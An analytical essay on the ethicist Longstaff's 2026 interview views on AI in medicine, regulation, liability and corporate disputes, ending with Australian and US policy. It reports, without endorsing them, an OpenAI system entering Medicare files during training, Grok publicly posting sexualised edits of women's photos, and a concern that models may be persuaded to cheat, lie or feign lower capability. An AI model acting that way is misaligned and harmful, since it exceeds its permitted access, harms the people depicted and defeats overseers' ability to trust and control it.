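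People may accept somewhat less accurate medical information if it comes from a human. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, a study of consultations before surgery, participants preferred a doctor with less accurate information to a more accurate AI assistant on its own.

Longstaff is therefore right that many people want another human's care, but most of these experiments suggest a modest preference, which good wording can outweigh. They also tested text rather than touch, and a hand on the shoulder could matter much more than a label on a message. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* points out that comparisons of AI and human empathy in health care have often relied on raters other than the patients.

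Some patients now turn to AI before any doctor has been able to console them. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* describes people who received test results before a professional had explained them, and who asked a chatbot to interpret screenshots of their reports. A hospital that took Longstaff's argument seriously would try to have someone call patients before their results appeared online, though that could mean a longer wait.

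Longstaff expects a similar preference for goods that show signs of a human maker. He mentions artisanal beer and bread, the hand-cut chip and the thumbprint in an old convict brick. A chip tastes much the same whoever cut the potato, so part of the attraction must be knowing that a person did it. Human work may also be less uniform. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, a single template matched 83 to 90 per cent of AI's replies in the main sample, while people's replies were more varied. But most shoppers still buy factory bread, and handmade bread appeals partly because it is unusual. The market for handmade goods can support some bakers and brewers, but probably not most of the office workers whom Longstaff expects AI to displace.

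### Radiologists and pathologists

In the 2025 essay, Longstaff says that radiologists and pathologists will be among the first workers AI makes redundant. In May 2026 he told Healy that expert systems could outperform many pathologists, yet the number of pathologists had not fallen. He expects surgeons to keep their jobs, even if robots come to see and cut more precisely than they do.

The later view fits the evidence better. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In the mid-2020s Britain's Royal College of Radiologists still reported a national shortfall of about 30 per cent.

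Longstaff says these professions survive because patients need a human to console them. That may be true of surgeons, but it can't explain much about pathologists, who mostly work in laboratories and send their reports to other doctors. The professions more likely survive because many AI tools look only for particular diseases, hospitals still want a doctor to sign the report, and faster reading encourages doctors to order more tests. Better software and new rules could weaken the first two protections. The total number of specialists would change slowly even if AI reduced demand for them, because they take many years to train and then work for decades. A fall in the number of young doctors entering these fields would be an earlier warning.

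### Longstaff's own use of AI

Longstaff told Healy that he had been enjoying Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, and was starting to use it more deeply in his work. He also subscribed to a service that offers a choice of models, but had used it less. He had not created an avatar, a digital stand-in for himself, by feeding Claude everything he had written and said. He said an avatar might perform as well as he does or better, but it is important that people who engage him get him personally. This is consistent with his view of the doctor, although philosophers work largely with words, where the experiments show AI at its strongest.

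He is hopeful that hallucinations, false statements that an AI system presents as fact, can be reduced. He likes having one system do the research and another check it, and mentioned Microsoft's work with Anthropic as an example. He thinks this removes much of the risk, though perhaps not all.

How many errors a second system removes depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first system gets 5 per cent of its statements wrong and the second catches nine out of ten errors. Only 0.5 per cent of the statements would be wrong and undetected. But if both systems learned half of those errors from the same sources, and the second misses all of that half while still catching nine out of ten of the rest, the figure rises to 2.75 per cent. A checker that looks up the original documents should therefore be more useful than one that relies on its training.

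## May 2026: how AI should be governed and who answers for it

Longstaff can protect himself by having one AI system check another, but that does not govern the companies that build them. In *You Can. But Should You?*, an episode of Day One's podcast *In The Blink Of AI with Georgie Healy*, he told Healy that the law is struggling to keep up with AI and that society has yet to talk seriously about the ethics. The podcast's episode list gives the release date as 29 May 2026. His starting point is "can does not imply should", a restatement of "ought before can". He compares the present situation to jelly and says AI developers need an ethical foundation, just as ballet dancers need a firm floor to move freely.

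### What a maker would have to show

Longstaff would leave it to the makers of an AI system to choose its values. They would then have to:

1. state the core values and principles behind the design;
2. show how the finished system reflects them;
3. build it so that a disinterested third party can check that they are still present;
4. use blockchain or a similar tool to preserve a record of the system's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it has changed, for as long as it is in use.

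More serious systems might also need approval before release, as medicines do. Automation of routine tasks would not.

The first requirement is easy to meet, since Anthropic and OpenAI already publish long documents on how their models should behave. The second is harder, because Longstaff also says nobody can trace exactly how today's systems reach a particular result. A maker therefore can't point to the part of the model that contains honesty.

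But a maker can test how the model behaves, and regulators still approve drugs on good evidence of their effects without a full explanation of how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and the pharmacologist John Vane did not show how it works until 1971. Testing a chatbot is harder in one respect, because users will ask it for things that no tester imagined, whereas future patients mostly resemble the people in a drug trial.

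A blockchain is a shared record in which each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry leaves a visible mismatch. An assessor could store a similar code computed from the model's file. A hospital could later recompute the code to check that it is running the version the assessor tested.

That would not tell the hospital whether the model was good. Even an unaltered model can misbehave when someone gives it a strange request or access to new tools. The Oxford computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, whom Shao (2026) interviewed in *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*, asks how we can be confident that nobody will persuade a model to cheat, lie or pretend to be less capable than it is. A provenance record cannot give us that confidence, but it makes other tests more useful, because a certificate means little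 if the maker can quietly swap the model afterwards.

The stated values might also be bad. A company could honestly declare that its chatbot exists to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible, and an assessor could confirm that it does. Longstaff relies partly on the market to address this, advising people to ask a supplier what values its system contains and how it monitors them, and to go elsewhere if the supplier can't say. This helps careful customers, but it does little for a woman whose face a stranger puts into a pornographic deepfake, because she never chose the supplier. The law has to make some values compulsory to protect her.

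Longstaff says his scheme doesn't limit innovation, since nobody would tell makers which values to build in. But it would still restrict them in other ways. Gathering evidence, paying assessors and waiting for approval all cost money, which would be harder on a start-up than on Google. A regulator that approves high-risk systems must also decide how safe they need to be, and that is a value the maker doesn't get to choose.

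His ballet comparison better supports the weaker claim that good rules can encourage more innovation than they prevent. Ministers take this view in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, where they call safety and innovation "complementary goals" because people are more willing to adopt technology they trust.

### Medicines have a stated use

Longstaff uses Claude Mythos as his example of a system that might need approval. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and said it had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company gave it only to selected organisations, so they could repair their systems. Longstaff says such a model could "go through the gate" if its intended purpose was clear and it was effective and safe.

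A drug trial can answer those questions because the drug has a stated use. Researchers give some patients with a particular disease a set dose and others a placebo or an existing treatment, then compare the results. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, can serve many purposes, as the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). With Mythos, even a clear purpose would not settle those questions, because an attacker can exploit the same software flaw that an engineer wants to fix.

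The comparison with medicines works better if approval also covers who may use the model. Many drugs are available only on prescription, and Anthropic imposed a similar limit itself when it released Mythos selectively. A regulator could approve a model for vetted security teams but not for the public, and could test every powerful model for particular dangers, whatever its stated purpose.

A check before an AI system's release can come too late, because it would not prevent harm during training. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI system entered public and non-public files of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, part of Australia's public health insurance system. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had obtained no personal details, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon,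 later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model went online in a way it should not. Drug companies need permission before they test a new medicine on people, so Longstaff's own analogy supports starting the checks earlier.

Exempting routine automation is riskier than it sounds. In the late 2010s the Australian government ran Robodebt, an automated scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Its central calculation was a simple one that spread a person's yearly income, taken from tax records, evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and lived on benefits for the other half. Their yearly income was A$26,000, so the scheme treated them as earning A$1,000 a fortnight, even in the months when they earned nothing, and could demand benefits back.

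Under Robodebt, the government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism". Approval should therefore depend on what a mistake could do to people, whether or not the software is sophisticated.

### Handguns and deepfakes

Longstaff thinks AI makers share responsibility for the unintended but predictable harm that results when they know their training data contains human biases, such as those about skin tone or postcodes, and do nothing. He compares them to gun manufacturers. He imagines a handgun with a fingerprint reader in the butt so that only the licensed owner can fire it, which he describes as restricting the gun's affordances. If a child kills another child with an unrestricted gun, he thinks the manufacturer shares the responsibility because it had the means to prevent this.

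When Healy asked who was at fault for deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, Longstaff returned to the handgun he had mentioned earlier in the interview. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X replied to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. After an outcry, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

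Longstaff did not go through the details, but under his test xAI fairly clearly shares the blame with the users who asked for the pictures. The abuse was foreseeable, because "nudify" apps had existed for years, and xAI's second measure suggests that it could have restricted the tool from the start.

The Grok case also shows a weakness in the handgun example. A fingerprint reader controls who fires the gun but not whom the owner shoots. A subscription fee has the same limitation, since a paying customer can humiliate a stranger as easily as anyone else. Image generators need limits on what people can make with them, even though a strict filter will sometimes block a harmless request from a swimwear shop. Filters are much weaker when a company publishes the model itself, because users can run it on their own computers and remove the filters.

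Sharing sexually explicit deepfakes without consent is already a crime in Australia. The government also plans a digital duty of care for companies. The law firm Gadens explains in *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* that companies would have to assess and reduce risks before harm occurs, whereas the existing online safety law relies on users' complaints. Longstaff's view of affordances supports having both criminal offences for users and a duty of care for companies.

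### Necessary fictions

Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan and nobody can work out why. Longstaff says the chief executive cannot use this ignorance as an excuse. Through what he calls a necessary fiction, society must treat her as if she knew what the system was doing, even though she could not have. Otherwise a company could escape responsibility by using technology that nobody understands.

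Longstaff's precedent is ministerial responsibility, the convention that ministers answer to parliament for their departments. A minister for social services can't watch every public servant and computer system, but has to answer for what goes wrong. He adds that ministers are volunteers who know what the job involves.

Much of the moral argument depends on this last point. In 2018 Beard and Longstaff argued that people are responsible only if they could have acted otherwise. The chief executive could not have known why the system refused the loan, so it is a fiction to say she knew, but she could have decided not to use a system she didn't understand.

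Ministerial responsibility is often weak in practice, because a minister who keeps the prime minister's support can usually survive a department's mistakes. Robodebt is an awkward example for Longstaff. No minister resigned over it, and Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services when the government developed the scheme, later became prime minister. The royal commission found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects.

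Longstaff could reply that companies also face courts, which enforce similar rules. An employer generally has to compensate people whom an employee negligently injures at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Under a law in force since September 2024, an Australian company can also commit a crime by failing to prevent an associate from bribing a foreign official. Prosecutors need not prove that the company knew about the bribe, but the company has a defence if it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

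That defence would improve Longstaff's proposal, because without it the law would treat careful and reckless companies alike. He doesn't say whether the chief executive should apologise, pay, resign or go to prison. Making the company pay is easy to justify, since somebody has to bear the loss and the company chose to take the risk. Imprisoning a person for something she could not have known about and took reasonable care to prevent is much harder to justify.

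Longstaff says responsibility passes to the company using an AI system to the extent that the system's makers have met their own obligations. But a small medical practice can't inspect an AI model, while the maker can correct a fault for every customer at once. If the maker's liability ended once it passed its checks, the practice would pay for defects that only the maker could have found. It would be fairer to let an injured patient claim against the practice and let the practice recover the money from the maker.

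### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a contract to supply AI to the US Department of Defense, which wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In a statement in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

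Healy asked Longstaff about the Pentagon's argument that domestic surveillance is acceptable because it is legal. He had already told her that laws can be unjust, as South Africa's apartheid laws were. He also doubted that the Pentagon was obeying the law, and mentioned its attacks on boats in the Caribbean, in which people clinging to wreckage died. He said it would be irresponsible to give such a department unlimited use of Mythos, which could be used to attack hospitals and other civilian infrastructure. He added that suppliers of weaker tools might reasonably decide differently, but he hoped they were thinking it through.

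Longstaff says Mythos helps explain why Anthropic would not write the Pentagon a "blank check". This is partly guesswork, because Anthropic announced Mythos only after the dispute had become public, and neither of Amodei's two objections was about cyberattacks.

Another objection, which Longstaff does not address, is that voters can remove a government but not the head of a private company who decides what their armed forces may do. But a company that declines to sell something isn't giving orders to the army, and the Pentagon could buy AI elsewhere, as it did from OpenAI. Longstaff's position is strongest as a defence of a supplier's right to refuse. He told Healy that the dispute had factored into his thinking about using Claude, which suggests some sympathy with the company.

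### OpenAI's move from charity to company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Musk, one of its founders, gave it about US$38 million and later sued over its move towards operating for profit. The case was in court when Healy raised it.

Longstaff sees a conflict between two goods. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his colleagues had made a kind of covenant with their donors to run a charity, but they had also promised to develop AI, which required billions of dollars that only investors would provide. Longstaff thinks Altman may not have been obliged to keep OpenAI a charity, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But he thinks Altman should have asked the donors to consent to the change or take their money back, and should have promised firm limits so that profit paid for the original purpose without replacing it.

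OpenAI did something like this at first. In 2019 it created a profit-making arm under the charity's control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. It dropped the caps in a 2025 restructuring, which left the charity with about a quarter of the company and the power to appoint its board.

Longstaff thinks an honest request for consent would have kept the two men out of court, though he accepts that Musk may simply bear a grudge. Emails that OpenAI published in 2024 show that Musk had discussed a for-profit version of OpenAI in 2017 and wanted control of it, so such a request might not have satisfied him.

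Whether charity was impossible also depends on what OpenAI was trying to do. A charity with US$38 million could not build the world's most advanced AI, but it could have paid for safety research. Longstaff calls OpenAI's work "the project that needs to be done" without addressing his own first question about any technology, which is whether it should exist at all.

### Safety pledges and ethics lessons

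Healy asked whether big technology companies' claims to prioritise safety and ethics mean anything. Longstaff said they would if they were true, but he suspected that many companies make them glibly, without understanding what the commitment implies. Asked what one thing he would change about AI, he said he would teach its builders the core ethical frameworks so that they could use them in their designs.

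The evidence for such teaching is mixed. In 2018 the software researchers McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work. Showing some of them their profession's code of ethics first made no detectable difference to their answers. Classes may have more effect. In a 2020 study, the philosophers Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had university students discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving in class. Meat's share of campus meal purchases then fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat, but did not change among the others.

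A developer who decides that a product should not exist has to overcome more than personal desire, because they could lose their job for refusing to build it. Longstaff's lessons would therefore work best alongside his outside checks, which give management a reason to listen to the developer.

### Australian plans and American audits

Australian policy has moved towards Longstaff's position since the interview. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, but by 2025 the government preferred light-touch regulation, as the law firm Lander & Rogers notes. On 15 July 2026 Albanese (2026), in *AI in Australia's interests*, promised national AI standards "with our values as the benchmark". Longstaff, by contrast, would let each maker choose its own.

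The Medicare incident, which OpenAI did not disclose until September, made safety more urgent. On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator that could impose significant penalties on frontier AI companies. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and use, and quickly report incidents to the government, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

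Independent evaluation resembles Longstaff's third-party assurance. Incident reporting is missing from his list, though medicines regulators collect reports of side effects after approving a drug. The announced safeguards do not include a medicines-style licence to release a model. A parliamentary inquiry came closer to this in October, when it recommended that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the inquiry also called for independent experts inside the leading companies.

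The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which is close to a necessary fiction. It has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident, including options for such an offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). None of this is law yet. The consultant Neely says in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026) that the government intends to legislate its standards in early 2027.

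Under a narrower rule that takes effect on 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect individuals. Neely notes that human review of the result does not remove the duty. The rule covers simple software as well as generative AI, including some of the routine automation that Longstaff would exempt from approval. But it only requires disclosure, so an organisation could comply while using a very bad program.

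In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement implements voluntary commitments the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose auditors before they know the standards.

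Longstaff asks for a disinterested third party, but an auditor paid by its client has an interest in keeping that client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about US$25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another US$27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. A regulator could reduce this conflict by appointing the AI auditors itself and paying them from an industry levy.
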